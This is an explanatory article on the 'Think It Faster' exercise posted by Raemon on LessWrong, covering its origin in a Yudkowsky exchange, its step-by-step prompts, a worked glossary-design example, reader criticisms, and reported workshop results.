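# The "Think It Faster" exercise: reviewing solved problems to find a shorter route to the answer

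## What is the exercise, and where did it come from?

"Think It Faster" is a written exercise for learning to solve hard problems faster. After solving one, you write down the steps you took, sketch a much shorter route to the same answer, and ask what you would have needed to know or notice to take that route the first time. Then you pick a task from the coming week and try to apply the lesson to it. Raemon, a moderator and team member at LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence, posted the exercise on 11 December 2024 as *The “Think It Faster” Exercise*.

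You can do it after a work project that dragged on, or after a practice puzzle. Raemon recommends two sources of puzzles. *Thinking Physics* is a textbook of multiple-choice questions about physical situations, most of which you can reason out with very little mathematics. *Baba Is You* is a video game in which the player rearranges the rules of each level to get through it. Raemon likes the game because it keeps surprising people, and each surprise is a chance to do a small review. By Raemon's strict standard, a problem probably took too long if it took more than 15 minutes and one query to a language model. Raemon grants that 15 minutes often wasn't possible, but finds that aiming for it usually exposes some waste anyway.

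Almost all the evidence about the exercise, including its origin, comes from Raemon's posts and other forum users' comments, in which people describe their own thinking from memory.

### A question on Twitter

The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a long-standing writer on AI risk. *How could I have thought that faster?* (mesaoptimizer, 2024) preserves the Twitter exchange in which he described it, which dates to 5 October 2021 according to the linked tweet's ID. Sarah Constantin, another writer in the same circles, had praised a piece of introspection about a small life problem, scheduling dates and then cancelling them. Yudkowsky replied that whenever he noticed anything like that, he would go back, find which steps of thought had been necessary, and "retrain myself to perform only those steps over the course of 30 seconds."

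Constantin answered that anyone who could do anything like this was far more able than people who use slower introspective methods, and didn't know whether to be impressed or to disbelieve it. Yudkowsky conceded that the trick might draw on his knowledge of how minds work, but asked whether Constantin constantly looked back and wondered, "How could I have thought that faster?" Constantin had never asked that question.

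He said he asked it every time a chain of thought felt long. He similarly looked for ways to simplify other people's mathematical proofs. Whenever an event surprised him, he looked for a change in his thinking that would have predicted it better "without predicting a bunch of other things worse". That last condition matters because it is easy to invent a rule after the fact that would have predicted one surprise, but much harder to find one that would also have kept his correct predictions intact.

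LessWrong users later disagreed about what Yudkowsky meant by "30 seconds". Seth Herd objected that nobody retrains anything in 30 seconds in the usual sense of training. ChristianKl took it as the time spent retraining, reasoning that if the faulty step lasts five seconds, 30 seconds is enough to run through a better version six times. HoVY took it as the length of the retrained thought, so that after however much practice it took, Yudkowsky could get through an equivalent problem in 30 seconds. The wording permits both readings, but ChristianKl's requires very fast learning, while HoVY's requires only that most of the original thinking was unnecessary. Raemon's exercise fits HoVY's reading better, since Raemon expects some of the abilities it identifies to take 20 or 100 hours to train.

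Yudkowsky started doing this consciously as a child, under the name "Shortening the Way", and did not promise that it would work for other people. He said you might have to be Eliezer Yudkowsky to do it, and that if he expected advanced AI to take longer to arrive, he would tell somebody to try it for 30 years and see what happened. Raemon once asked him for more detail and came away thinking that Yudkowsky had done it for so long that he could no longer break it into steps. The written steps are therefore Raemon's, and Raemon does not know whether Yudkowsky would endorse them.

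### Feedback loops first

Raemon had meanwhile reached a similar question from another direction. In August 2023 Raemon published *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, a proposal for training people to think better. A feedback loop is a cycle of acting, seeing how well it went, and adjusting. An archer sees the result of a shot within a second or two, but someone working to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened may not learn for decades whether the work helped. Raemon claimed that hard things are hard because their feedback loops are bad, and that people can improve even at these by inventing better loops and then practicing. The proposal came partly from frustration that, after twelve years, Raemon felt better at thinking but not "overwhelmingly obviously better".

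The proposal has five elements:

1. Deliberate practice, meaning effortful training at the edge of your ability with clear feedback on each attempt. Raemon wanted exercises from a variety of domains, with clear-cut answers or a score to push up.
2. Metacognition, which is noticing and steering your own thinking. Here it means that once you know whether you got the answer right, you work out what you could have done better.
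3. Better practice loops. You look for exercises, or design them, that come closer to your real goals and still have checkable answers.
4. Better loops in real life. You find the places in your job where your reasoning holds you back, and reflect on those as well, though the results are vaguer and slower to arrive.
5. "Illegible goodness", Raemon's name for trying things that seem helpful even if you can't explain why.

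Raemon started with *Thinking Physics*, mostly because the book was at hand, and built three nested loops around it. In the innermost loop, you solve a puzzle, aiming for 95% confidence in the answer, and then reflect on how you could have solved it better. You grade yourself partly on the answer but mainly on whether you learned something new about how to think, and then you choose the next puzzle. The middle loop is a slower check on whether you are getting better at *Thinking Physics* puzzles in general. In the outermost loop, you check whether you are getting better at your job and which exercises would help most with that. This loop matters most but gives the least clear feedback, because whether you now design better forum software is a matter of opinion, while you can look up whether you understood a steam locomotive.

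The reflection step in the innermost loop grew into Think It Faster. *Solve Thinking Physics*, a companion post from 2023, turned it into an instruction for readers. They were to solve three puzzles, writing down a probability for every option so that they couldn't fudge the result afterwards, and then think about how they could have solved each one better. Anything might count as a lesson, including a strategy such as simplifying the problem, the discovery that you were tired and needed a break, or an odd reluctance to look at some part of the question. The suggested session was 20 minutes alone, 20 with a friend, and 20 discussing how you both approached the puzzles.

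The other half of the exercise, the part about next week's tasks, also has a precursor from 2023. People came to Raemon's trial workshops willing to spend a few days but not months, and it seemed useful to ask them after the puzzles how the workshop related to their day jobs and which skills would carry over.

Raemon's larger purpose was to train research taste, the judgement about which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. The motivating case was AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its most respected researchers disagree about which parts are hard and even about what counts as progress, so a newcomer can't just copy the experts. Raemon sketched an expensive test in which a large group would work through hard problems from very different fields in random order, predicting as they went whether their current approach would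 work. If people who reached a given problem late in the programme did better on it than people who reached it early, the training was helping. Raemon called this plan a first draft. Some readers doubted that feedback loops suit a science as young as alignment.

### A turn towards better plans

By February 2024 Raemon had grown less keen on brute practice. *Rationality Research Report*, written after six weeks of full-time work on the project, gives the time needed to improve noticeably as 40 hours over two weeks for *Thinking Physics* and 30 to 50 hours over some months for a video game. The practice was exhausting and used up the best hours of the working day. Raemon still thought it undervalued, but began to look for skills that "just click", and settled on making plans ten times better than your current ones. This involves coming up with several plans you could believe in, looking for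 the ways each would fail, estimating what each is worth, and actually dropping your favourite if another is far better.

*Baba Is You* seems to have become part of the project with this change of direction. *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*, Raemon's running collection of the project's posts, includes an exercise that uses the game to practise making plans and anticipating surprises. In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*, Raemon says the most important skill of that period was "metastrategic brainstorming", which means coming up with ways to make some progress when a situation looks hopeless.

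### Is it only learning from mistakes?

mesaoptimizer reposted the Yudkowsky exchange on 11 March 2024, and the comments underneath soon turned to whether there was anything new in it. The user lc "thought everybody did this" and gave an example from programming. You spend six hours on a job that felt like three. You see that you should have tested one piece before building the whole system, and you turn that into a general lesson: write small test programs instead of 2,500 new lines that you then have to debug all at once. Next time you apply it.

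Said Achmiz had learned to program without doing anything that sounded like the exercise, and was not sure what doing it would mean. Achmiz argued that the usual reason a job overruns is a bad estimate, and saw the rest of lc's example as ordinary learning from experience, with no visible connection to retraining your thoughts in 30 seconds.

LGS made what is probably the best objection. After a hard math contest problem, LGS does ask what the key trick was, but finds that this gives a lesson rather than a shorter path. Faced with the same problem again and no memory of the solution, LGS would still have to try many different things. RobertM agreed that looking for the lesson differs from looking for a shorter path, and thought that was the point, since knowing how to reach the right answer faster next time is obviously useful. quetzal_rainbow added that some facts can only be discovered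 by working on the problem, so there is no use blaming yourself for having lacked them. You can still ask how someone with the same initial information but a better way of making decisions would have approached it.

Elsewhere in the thread, quetzal_rainbow quoted an example of this. A gambler bets on 32, the wheel comes up 23, and the gambler says, "I should have bet 23." The gambler couldn't have known that beforehand. It would be more useful to notice that the bet lost money on average. It is even better to list the moments when the gambler could have noticed this: when a partner was trying to explain expected value, when the gambler felt a pang of guilt leaving the house, and when the gambler had a qualm just before the bet.

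Achmiz seems right that the ingredients are familiar, and lc's programming lesson is the sort of thing Raemon's exercise is meant to produce. But an ordinary post-mortem can stop at the mistake, whereas in this exercise you go back through your own train of thought for clues you half noticed, using only what you knew then. LGS's objection is strongest when a problem depends on a single trick that you will never need again, and much weaker for work like debugging, where the same mistakes recur every week. Even for one-off problems, Olli Järviniemi added, people tend to start from "there is not much I could have done better", when it should be a conclusion they reach after some thought.

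### From a short review to a worksheet

Raemon, who had become interested in the question independently a few weeks before the repost, also posted in that thread. By then Raemon had a written procedure that took about 30 minutes. It involved listing in detail what you actually thought, then listing the shortest steps by which a superintelligence, or someone 40 IQ points smarter, would reliably have reached the answer. The finished exercise includes both lists. Raemon reported that so far the change was being able to point to specific earlier moments and the clues missed in them, where previously it had felt as if nothing could have gone faster. It was still unclear how long it would take before anyone actually thought faster, and Raemon had not yet tried the 30-second retraining.

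The finished exercise grew out of the *Thinking Physics* reviews. Since 2023 Raemon had been ending various practice exercises with an ad hoc review of about ten minutes, and during 2024 developed this into the hour-long version published in December. A variant text of the December post, *The Think It Faster Exercise*, doesn't quite match this timeline. In it, Raemon remembers the reviews taking about an hour at first and then shrinking to five or ten minutes, and doesn't mention the half-hour procedure from March. Most likely the review got longer as Raemon added prompts about future tasks, then shorter again with practice.

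The *“Think it Faster” worksheet* followed on 8 February 2025. It has nearly the same prompts but omits most of the explanation and all of the worked examples. Raemon wasn't sure whether newcomers should start with the worksheet or the long post, and asked readers which they preferred.

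## How do you do it, step by step?

In Part I of the exercise, you review the problem you have just solved. In Part II, you try to apply the lesson to the coming week, and in Part III, you condense everything into a five-minute version. Raemon advises jotting down a few quick ideas under each prompt and then going through the prompts again, rather than working through them exhaustively in order, because each pass makes it clearer how the pieces fit together.

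First, you pick problems that you suspect took longer than they needed to. With practice, you also include problems that took a long time even if you didn't suspect they could have gone faster. A reader of the *"Think it Faster" worksheet* asked about two borderline cases: having a film star's name on the tip of your tongue for an hour, and debugging a graphics program that starts to look right once you flip two coordinates. Raemon was pretty optimistic about the debugging case and less so about the film star.

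### Three days on a glossary

In a comment on mesaoptimizer's repost of the Yudkowsky exchange, CstineSublime asked for an annotated account of someone reducing a habit of thought to its essential parts. The closest example in Raemon's post comes from their day job designing LessWrong's user interface.

The site was adding automatic glossaries. According to *JargonBot Beta Test*, the announcement of the feature, a language model picks out terms readers might not know, drafts an explanation of each, and guesses which ones are worth including. Readers don't see the explanations by default, so authors need a screen for approving or editing them. Raemon spent three days designing that screen.

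The glossary interface had to be easy to skim but show enough of each definition for the author to make a decision. It also had to be small, so as not to bother people who didn't care about glossaries, and simple, while still making clear everything an author could do there. Raemon tried a table of contents with a section showing the definitions in full, but this took up a lot of space and was overwhelming to look at. Three days of adjustments mostly traded one problem for another. Then a colleague, Oliver Habryka, said that the information hierarchy was "all over the place", meaning roughly that you couldn't tell what to look at first. He fiddled with the design for 20 minutes and found something that Raemon considered dramatically better.

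### Part I: finding a shorter route

The prompts for the review are, in order:

1. State the solution and its most important details. (Only the worksheet has this one.)
2. List the steps you actually took, in chronological order, as best you remember.
3. List the fewest steps in which a "magical superintelligence" could have got there.
4. Add steps to the short list until it no longer feels like cheating.
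5. Find the wasted motion in the long list, and ask what it would have taken to skip it.
6. Mark each moment when you could have turned to a more productive thought but didn't, such as a clue you almost noticed or a part of the problem you were avoiding.
7. Name the skills and principles that would have got you to the answer quickly.

Raemon doesn't set out the glossary case as two lists, but they are easy to reconstruct. The long one runs from the table of contents, through the feeling that the page was too much, to three days of adjustments and Habryka's arrival. The short one has a single step, "make a list of one-line items", since that is more or less what the solution was, and LessWrong already displayed its posts that way. At this stage the short list is cheating, because it gives no reason why anyone would have thought of the answer. To get rid of the magic, Raemon looked for as many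 believable routes to it as possible:

- Talk to Habryka earlier.
- Notice that the job was dragging on and do the exercise in the middle of it.
- Do some of the metastrategic brainstorming that Raemon already recommended to other people, even for jobs of a few hours. This might have led to the idea of listing all the constraints.
- Think directly about the design principles. Raemon had noticed that the page was annoying without a table of contents and less overwhelming without one, and could have looked for a third option.
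- Take a break and start again without the accumulated preconceptions, perhaps by imagining an author who has just finished a complicated post, scrolls down, and meets the glossary for the first time.
- Aim for simplicity from the start.

One commenter thought that asking for help sooner is underrated. It is also the only route on the list with direct evidence, since Habryka improved the design within 20 minutes of seeing it. The other five are guesses about what Raemon might have thought. But Raemon wanted to know how to have improved the design without Habryka, and asking for help sooner wouldn't have answered that.

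A list of routes isn't enough, because Raemon hadn't taken any of them. The next step is to ask what smallest nudge would have led you to the answer. General-purpose techniques do badly on this test, because you have to remember to think about your thinking and then still get to the right design without having seen it. Raemon decided that the shortest route was to try the simplest thing first. Raemon had actually started with the most obvious thing, which is somewhat different. The easiest places to change course were the moments when Raemon felt that the page was a little hard to parse but didn't treat this as a big deal.

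At this stage, the 15-minute standard keeps you from settling for a small saving. If you only ask how to trim three days, you will probably get down to two by making the same adjustments faster, whereas getting down to 15 minutes requires a different approach. Raemon also uses the standard as a reminder of how much room for improvement there is, and suggests picturing a senior designer who goes straight to a good solution and asking what that person has that you lack. Habryka's 20 minutes make the standard seem less absurd, but he started from a draft on which three days of work had already exposed the difficulties, so he might have taken longer from scratch.

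### How general should the lesson be?

Raemon drew a second lesson from watching Habryka, who seemed to be asking better questions, such as how to give the page one clear and simple hierarchy. Raemon had been treating the trade-offs as fixed and choosing among them. The alternative is to identify every constraint, including any that seem impossible to meet together, and not consider the design finished until it meets them all. You can set some aside to make progress, as long as you remember that this is temporary. In this case, it helped to hide most of the buttons until the author starts to use the glossary, and to merge the table of contents and the detailed section into one view that served most of the purposes of both. Raemon adds that you need to be dissatisfied with trade-offs without getting too worked up about it.

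You can state this lesson more or less broadly, and *The “Think It Faster” Exercise* gives four versions:

| | Design tactics | General method |
|---|---|---|
| **For user interfaces** | Don't overwhelm people; make the hierarchy clear; remove, simplify or combine parts | Identify all the constraints on the final design and follow a plan that can meet them all |
| **Elsewhere** | Use the same tactics when designing a ritual or an event centre | Do the same for any difficult problem |

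Raemon finds all four useful except the general method restricted to interfaces. The tactics are worth keeping because the same design problems will come up again. The broadest version is for anything hard enough to take several hours. Raemon later applied it to developing feedbackloop-first rationality, asking how a year's progress could have taken about a month.

In Raemon's experience, people mostly generalise too little, so Raemon advises erring on the side of generalising too much until it causes problems. An example of such a problem would be rethinking all the constraints of a familiar kind of interface problem when you already know which tactics would work.

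### Turning skills into principles

After the first few prompts, many people conclude that they couldn't possibly have done better. Raemon thinks this is almost always false but has found little use in arguing about it. It works better to ask which skills, with 20 or 100 hours of training, would have let you find the answer by intuition. It is hard to answer "none" when the question allows for training you haven't had.

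Raemon had seen such skill 17 years earlier, in a first job at a printing company. After Raemon had worked for four hours on a client's brochure, a senior partner with ten years' experience looked at it, said it had a lot of problems, and went straight to a better design. That much experience takes years to gain, and even 100 hours of practice is a lot for a skill you may seldom need. So the next step is to ask whether you'll need the skill often. If you will, it may be worth training deliberately.

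In the meantime, you can translate the skill into a principle, a short instruction that you can recall immediately and that points your thinking in the right direction. In the glossary case, the skill was noticing that the page felt overwhelming and picturing how it would look to a newcomer, which takes taste and imagination. The principles were two questions that are easy to remember, "What are the constraints?" and "How can this have a clear, simple hierarchy?" These questions are at best a partial substitute for the skill, because a beginner can still misjudge whether a hierarchy is clear. But asking them will at least get the beginner to look at the hierarchy instead of moving buttons around.

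### Doesn't everything look easy in hindsight?

Once you know the answer, almost any route to it looks like one you could have taken. The worksheet allows for this in the first draft of the short list, where you can imagine either a superintelligence or a "maximally epistemically lucky" person, whose every thought happens to fall on the shortest path. That person is like the gambler who wishes he had bet on 23. You then add steps until the list stops feeling magical, which replaces the luck with reasons that were available at the time, such as the qualm the gambler remembers having before the bet.

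Olli Järviniemi suggested also asking how you could have thought that with less information. People excuse a mistake by saying they couldn't have known, but they make poor use of the information they have and can reach new conclusions just by thinking for longer. Järviniemi therefore suspects that refusing to draw any lesson is often stubbornness disguised as humility, but grants that you can overfit by drawing a rule that suits one case and misleads you in others.

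To guard against overfitting, Raemon requires that the short list not commit you to spending effort all the time on minor clues, or to thoughts that would be unproductive in other situations. This is the right condition, but it's hard to check from a single case. Raemon felt that the glossary page was hard to parse, and it turned out to matter. To know whether to stop every time that happens, you would also need to know how often a page feels hard to parse and turns out fine, which you can't learn from a review of things that went badly. The same three days also yielded two morals, to try the simplest thing and to meet all the constraints, with no way of telling which would have worked sooner. The lessons from Part I are therefore best treated as guesses to try out.

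The gambler begins each version of the lesson with "I'm such a fool". Sherrinford, another commenter, suggested that most people would do better to leave that out, in case the self-blame becomes part of how they see themselves.

### Part II: thinking it faster the first time

Raemon calls the steps so far the easy part. The hard part is noticing that you are about to think too slowly about something, and doing something else instead. Raemon admits to having no well-defined exercise for this.

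A lesson can be hard to apply even when it is fresh. Raemon was building a system of prompts for a language model and assumed that it would need an elaborate set of examples, which took days to write and refine. The simplest prompt, with only one example, did better. The lesson Raemon wrote down was to try the dumb simple thing first. The next day, Raemon and colleagues tried something elaborate on another problem, and eventually realised that the simple thing would work there too. This is the same lesson as in the glossary case, and Raemon still reports not applying it enough. After one day, forgetting can't be the whole explanation. More likely, nothing about the second problem reminded them of the lesson in time to use it.

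The prompts in Part II are meant to fix this by attaching the lesson to particular occasions before it fades. You gather your skills and principles into one list, then write down past situations in which they would have helped, future situations in which they might, and one to three tasks from the coming week. You can also start with the tasks, looking for one in the next few days that you expect to take a long time, that confuses you, or that you expect to solve by tinkering without much of a plan. If the lesson from today's puzzle doesn't fit any of them, the tasks may still suggest which lessons to watch for or what sort of puzzle to practise on next. Lessons from your job are more likely to fit, because you probably do similar things there every week.

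Then you get more detailed:

1. Take one of the past situations and briefly run through how the lesson would have changed it.
2. Take a future one and imagine what you hope to do. Imagine forgetting to do it as well, and ask why you forgot and what would have prevented it.
3. Write three plans for remembering and applying the lesson this week. They can be rough, or even bad, but ideally they include something to do right now and something to do later.
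4. Pick the plans that seem worthwhile and predict whether each will work. If one doesn't seem likely to, improve it until you would be surprised if it failed.
5. Do whatever you can do immediately.

A trigger-action plan suits this naturally: you resolve to do a certain thing whenever you notice a certain cue. The worksheet suggests starting with the cue that things feel confusing or muddled and you aren't sure of the next step. For the prompting lesson, a plan might be "When I start writing a second example, I will first test the prompt with one." This is easier to act on than "try the simple thing first", because you can tell when you are writing a second example but may not notice that you are overcomplicating something. The prediction gives you some feedback on the plan, since by the end of the week you know whether you remembered it.

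One reader of the worksheet keeps past lessons in a file and reviews some weekly and others monthly. After a couple of days, the reader wanted to stop just rereading the lessons and instead think, at each review, of a specific occasion in the next week or month when the lesson might matter. This is much the same step as in Part II.

Matt Goldenberg, who teaches thinking techniques to clients, doubts that remembering is the only obstacle. In a comment on mesaoptimizer's repost, Goldenberg wrote that people learn a tool that works and then don't use it because something in them resists. Even after they deal with the resistance, they don't use the tool automatically, so Goldenberg tries to get them to see using it as part of who they are. If that is right, no trigger will be enough for someone who has a reason to avoid the better thought, such as a designer who doesn't want to show a colleague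 an unfinished page.

### Part III: the five-minute version

Raemon recommends doing the exercise thoroughly the first couple of times, to see how the parts fit together, and then making a short version, since you can't practise something often if every attempt takes an hour. Raemon now mostly uses the short version.

Raemon lets you decide what goes into the short version of the exercise. You look back over what you have just written, pick out the most important thoughts, and ask which prompts would have led you to them. You do this quickly, because going straight to the most important thought is a skill worth practising. You use the short version the next time you notice you took too long. Raemon expects most people to find at least one to three such moments a week.

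One reader's version is a template for a note-taking program. A keystroke inserts four headings: the main insights, the steps taken, how one could have done it much faster, and how to act in future, with example cases. A second reader had made a much longer template, which included a confidence score out of ten, but decided to use the first reader's template after seeing it.

### The reversed question

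*Which chains-of-thought was that faster than?* (Emrik, 2024) proposes starting from thinking that went well, whereas the steps above start from thinking that went badly. Emrik likes Yudkowsky's question and gives an example of using it. While working out from first principles which functions have a given derivative, Emrik spent about ten seconds trying to picture the answer directly. It went better after Emrik recalled a few functions known to have that derivative and retraced the steps from each, first forwards and then backwards. Emrik's lesson was to produce some specific examples first when struggling to generalise.

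But Emrik thinks it is more important to ask the reverse. When you finish a good piece of thinking, still remember how it went, and have a hunch that something about it was unusually effective, you ask which of your other ways of thinking it was faster than. For example, Emrik noticed that it was much easier to plan by drawing variables and arrows on paper than by holding everything in mind. Emrik then asked when paper helps, rather than just deciding to use it more, and concluded that it is good for mapping complicated relations among a few variables but bad for comparing one idea against many remembered cases.

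Emrik also asked why paper was so unappealing if it worked so well, and connected this with an experiment in which university students had to carry one of two buckets to the end of an alley. Although the experimenters stressed that they should choose the easier task, the students tended to take the bucket nearer the start and so carried it further, apparently to get the first step over with. Starting to think without fetching a pen may be a similar mistake.

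Emrik argues for the reversed question on the grounds that good ideas are rare and bad habits are common. If you have just had a good idea, you can easily find several habits it would improve, but if you start from a bad habit, you have to search for a good idea. Where good ideas are plentiful and bad habits are hard to spot, the advice is to start from the habit instead. The glossary case fits the argument quite well. Raemon spent three days without finding the good idea, got it from Habryka, and then easily thought of other places to use it. One reader worried that the question had so many conditions that it would rarely come up, except for people already busy improving themselves.

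### Is speed the right goal?

James Stephen Brown objected that speed is the wrong thing to aim for. Raemon's alternative name for the exercise, "Think It Sooner", describes most of it better. Outside the five-minute version, the prompts have you find the useful thought earlier and skip the ones that contributed nothing, without thinking any faster. Raemon, for example, could have thought of a simple list on the first morning while thinking at an ordinary pace.

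The new name doesn't resolve a worry DPiepgrass raised under the repost. A single error in a chain of reasoning can ruin the conclusion, and someone who keeps cutting steps may cut the one that would have caught it. DPiepgrass thought Yudkowsky's own arguments about the danger of AI had suffered from this, leaving out too much to be convincing. As a programmer, DPiepgrass had always gone back over working code to make it cleaner and more general, which was slow but built intuitions that many other developers lacked.

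How much this matters depends on how soon you would find out about a mistake. In *Thinking Physics* you look up the answer, and a bad interface annoys people the first time they use it, so cutting a step to see what happens carries little risk. In work where an error may not surface for years, a step that looks wasted in review may have been a check that happened to find nothing. A commenter on Emrik's post describes slowing down on purpose when fixing on an idea too quickly would make it harder to see the alternatives. The commenter suggests learning to recognize these cases through a review much like Raemon's, in which you check, whenever you notice that you have got stuck on a wrong answer, whether you could have predicted it when you started.

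## What results have been reported?

Raemon has written more about the results than anyone else. A reader of the December 2024 post asked for real-world feedback and for concrete examples where the exercise had helped enough to justify the effort. Raemon replied in February 2025 with three tests, each closer than the last to what matters:

1. Does a review turn up anything relevant to the things Raemon regularly does?
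2. Does Raemon later notice moments when a technique might lead to the answer sooner?
3. Does Raemon use the technique at those moments, and does it seem to save time?

Raemon admitted that the last question isn't "ironclad" feedback, but thought it pretty good in combination with common sense. Because Raemon can only solve a problem for the first time once, saying that a technique saved an hour requires guessing how long the job would have taken without it. Someone who has just listed their wasted steps may guess too high.

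By then Raemon had picked up some new habits, including using a debugging checklist, trying the simple thing first, and working with a thinking assistant, someone hired to sit with you while you work and help you keep to your goals and habits. These seemed to be working, but Raemon couldn't easily tell how much time they saved. Raemon used to ask colleagues for help when stuck on a bug, so the main benefit was that they were interrupted less. Raemon may even spend longer on a given bug than before. Mapping out all the constraints, the lesson from the glossary, didn't work reliably yet, because it takes many smaller skills that vary with the situation. Raemon expected it to become important over the following year.

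### The review after two years

Raemon reassessed the exercise after two years of practice, in a comment under *The “Think It Faster” Exercise* written no later than 19 January 2026. Raemon writes that the exercise is most obviously useful when you get a concrete new habit from it and actually adopt that habit. Many of Raemon's habits are specific to debugging. The more general ones are to stop and deliberately work out a strategy when you have a blurry sense of not quite knowing what to do, or feel that you are flailing.

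Raemon's "biggest realization" concerned the five-minute version, which the original post mentions almost as an afterthought. Raemon does it about three times a week and gets most of the value from it. Doing the hour-long version first still feels useful to Raemon, as a way to see what is possible, but this advice is based on Raemon's own progression from the long version to the short one. Raemon had never tried teaching people the short version from the start, and thought it would be embarrassing not to find out whether the hour is basically unnecessary.

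The exercise also combined well with a long-term thinking assistant, who reminded Raemon of the habits. The reminders were probably useful, since Raemon had soon forgotten to "try the simple thing first." After a year with an assistant, Raemon credited the arrangement with making new habits easier to gain and, because there was someone to answer to, with getting work done at all. Raemon knew of a senior researcher who felt two to four times as productive after getting an assistant, though *Rationality Research Report* mentions failures as well as successes. If an assistant can help that much without the exercise, someone who uses both can't easily tell which one is responsible.

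Apart from getting better at particular skills, Raemon feels much more "intellectually generative" than before starting this kind of practice. Raemon had said so before, and admits to having hardly any more evidence for it now. Raemon also gained work experience during the two further years of practice, which could produce the same feeling.

None of these gains come from the 30-second retraining that Yudkowsky described. In the comments on the December post, Raemon said the exercise left out follow-up drilling because it was too early to know which steps were worth drilling, and wondered whether to give the drilling a higher priority. Raemon's reported gains are therefore closer to lc's programming lesson than to running the same train of thought in a fraction of the time.

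### What the practice cost

Doing the five-minute version three times a week takes about 13 hours a year, compared with 40 hours for Raemon's two weeks of *Thinking Physics*. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 40 hours included solving the puzzles and the five minutes cover only the review. But the main attraction of reviewing real work is that it requires no extra problem-solving, since Raemon had to do that work anyway.

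Practice didn't always help, either. *Raemon's Deliberate ("Purposeful?") Practice Club* describes a month spent practising Downwell, an action video game that Raemon had already worked at on and off for years without rapid progress. Raemon tried pretty hard but didn't get much better, and thought this was partly because the practice needed the best hours of the day. Raemon did become aware of many missing small skills, which suggests that a review can show people where they went wrong without making them much better at the task.

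Raemon also accepts a distinction between deliberate and purposeful practice. Deliberate practice in the strict sense uses methods proven to bring people quickly to the frontier of a skill. Nobody has such a method for thinking in general, so Raemon's training is purposeful practice, which means working hard at your weak points with exercises that may not be the right ones.

### The April 2024 workshop

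Raemon has also used the question with groups. *“Fractal Strategy” Workshop Report* (2024) describes a four-day workshop on making better plans that Raemon ran with Eli Tyre in April 2024. On the first day, participants solved a *Baba Is You* puzzle and a question from GPQA, a set of science questions that scientists from other fields can't reliably answer even with half an hour and Google. After each, they asked themselves, "How could I have thought that faster?" They also made numerical estimates while playing another video game. On the second day, they wrote at least two big-picture plans for their own work. On the third, they chose their own exercises and then worked on the best alternative plan. On the last day, they planned the next week and decided what to keep doing. They made predictions throughout the workshop.

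Nine people came to the workshop and two dropped out. Raemon asked how worthwhile it had been compared with what else they could have been doing, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant about the same. The eight scores were 5, 4, 5, 7, 6, 7, 6 and 4, an average of 5.5. Since only seven people finished, at least one score came from someone who dropped out, which makes the average a bit more credible than one taken only from people who liked the workshop enough to finish it.

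Participants said they would have paid about $800 on average for the workshop, with answers from $300 to $1,500. The answers fell into fairly distinct groups, and Raemon thought the people who got more out of it were at a stage of life where planning was obviously what held them back. For an ideal version tailored to them, they would have paid about $5,000. It's easy to name a generous price after attending, and Raemon wanted to charge for future workshops partly to check that people valued them enough to pay.

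The effect on people's plans was smaller. Nobody made a major change to a long-term plan, which Raemon admitted might not have been a realistic goal for one workshop. One person's original plan became a step in a new one, two people gave more weight to ideas they already had, and one realised how badly they needed a vacation. Two no longer had a concrete plan after spending much of the workshop thinking about how they ought to plan. Raemon had needed about three weeks to change plans significantly when applying the same techniques alone, so four days may have been too short.

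These scores are weak evidence about Think It Faster. The question came up after two puzzles on the first day, but the average of 5.5 covers all four days, including the company and the time set aside to think about one's career. There was no comparison group, and nobody measured whether participants solved later problems faster. Participants also used only the question itself, since Raemon didn't publish the full exercise until December. The scores do show that most of a small group who chose to come thought the four days were a better use of time than their usual work.

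### A participant's account from October

*Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* (2024) gives a more detailed account of a later workshop, held on 4–6 October 2024, which Raemon had shortened to two and a half days. Its author is a research lead at Timaeus, an AI safety research group, and believed in deliberate practice before attending.

Here the question came with a technique called live logging, in which you write down your thoughts as you have them. You then search the log for the earliest point at which you could have had the insight, and for the thought that would have led to it. This removes one weakness of the exercise, which otherwise relies on you to remember your earlier thoughts once you know the answer.

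In the participant's favourite exercise, you have to plan a complete solution to a *Baba Is You* level before making any moves, as if every experiment would take weeks of engineering. The participant did three levels over two sessions and, after much reflection, realised that in all three they had ruled out possibilities too early because they were sure of how the game worked. Once, only one solution seemed possible. It failed when they tried it, and they immediately saw the right one.

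An error that turns up in all three puzzles is probably a real tendency, which makes it better evidence for a lesson than a single review can give. Raemon's glossary review, for example, left him with two competing lessons. However, all three puzzles came from *Baba Is You*, a game designed to trip up players who are sure of the rules.

The participant valued the workshop at between $1,000 and $10,000, and thought it could be worth more than $100,000 to someone who tried really hard to adopt its methods and was in a position to use them. A few weeks later, the participant guessed that applying the methods had already saved days of time, but this was a forecast of savings over the next few months, and it covered metastrategic brainstorming and other kinds of practice together. The participant chose to keep practising noticing one's own thoughts, metastrategic brainstorming and live logging.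 "How could I have thought that faster?" wasn't on the list, although live logs are useful material for it.

### Do the effects last?

In the January 2026 review, Raemon says the exercise "produces interesting results locally" at workshops, but suspects it helps less in the long run because people don't have a good system for keeping up habits. In February 2024, before either workshop, Raemon had already worried that people would make some better plans, become temporarily better at planning, then sort of forget about it and move on. The planned remedy was a weekly practice session or check-in for 6 to 12 months. After the April workshop, Raemon still considered weekly coaching necessary but wasn't providing it, because it was expensive and the workshop was still changing.

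Raemon's suspicion is plausible, and it is somewhat more credible because Raemon volunteered it despite having good reason to want the workshops to work. But it is still an impression, and Raemon held it before there was anything to observe. Messaging each participant six months later to ask which habits they still used would have been an easy way to check.

### What readers say

Two readers of the worksheet made note templates for the short version. When someone asked one of them for an update, the reader replied, "Nothing that came directly from this template." The reader had used a shorter version for a while and had "a bit of luck" learning to think things faster, and credited this partly to remembering the idea after working on the template. If so, most of the benefit came from having the question in mind rather than from filling in the form.

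Other reports are more enthusiastic. Emrik, who proposed the reversed question, wrote in *Which chains-of-thought was that faster than?* that the original had "already paid its rent several times over". The reader who asked Raemon for real-world feedback had personal notes on similar reviews and said they had really helped.

The strongest praise came from someone founding a company to build AI tools for improving performance. The company grew out of the founder's personal system for using purposeful practice, metastrategic brainstorming and Think It Faster more regularly. The founder had struggled mainly with remembering to use a technique and having clear instructions at hand, which is close to Raemon's complaint about habits. The founder said that, with the system in place, Raemon's work had affected them more than reading Yudkowsky's essays on rationality or practising techniques from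 the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on thinking. The founder was confident enough to bet months of work on the method and planned to collect data on it during a research fellowship. But the founder started a company around the method and so has a strong motive to believe in it, and the praise is for several techniques together.

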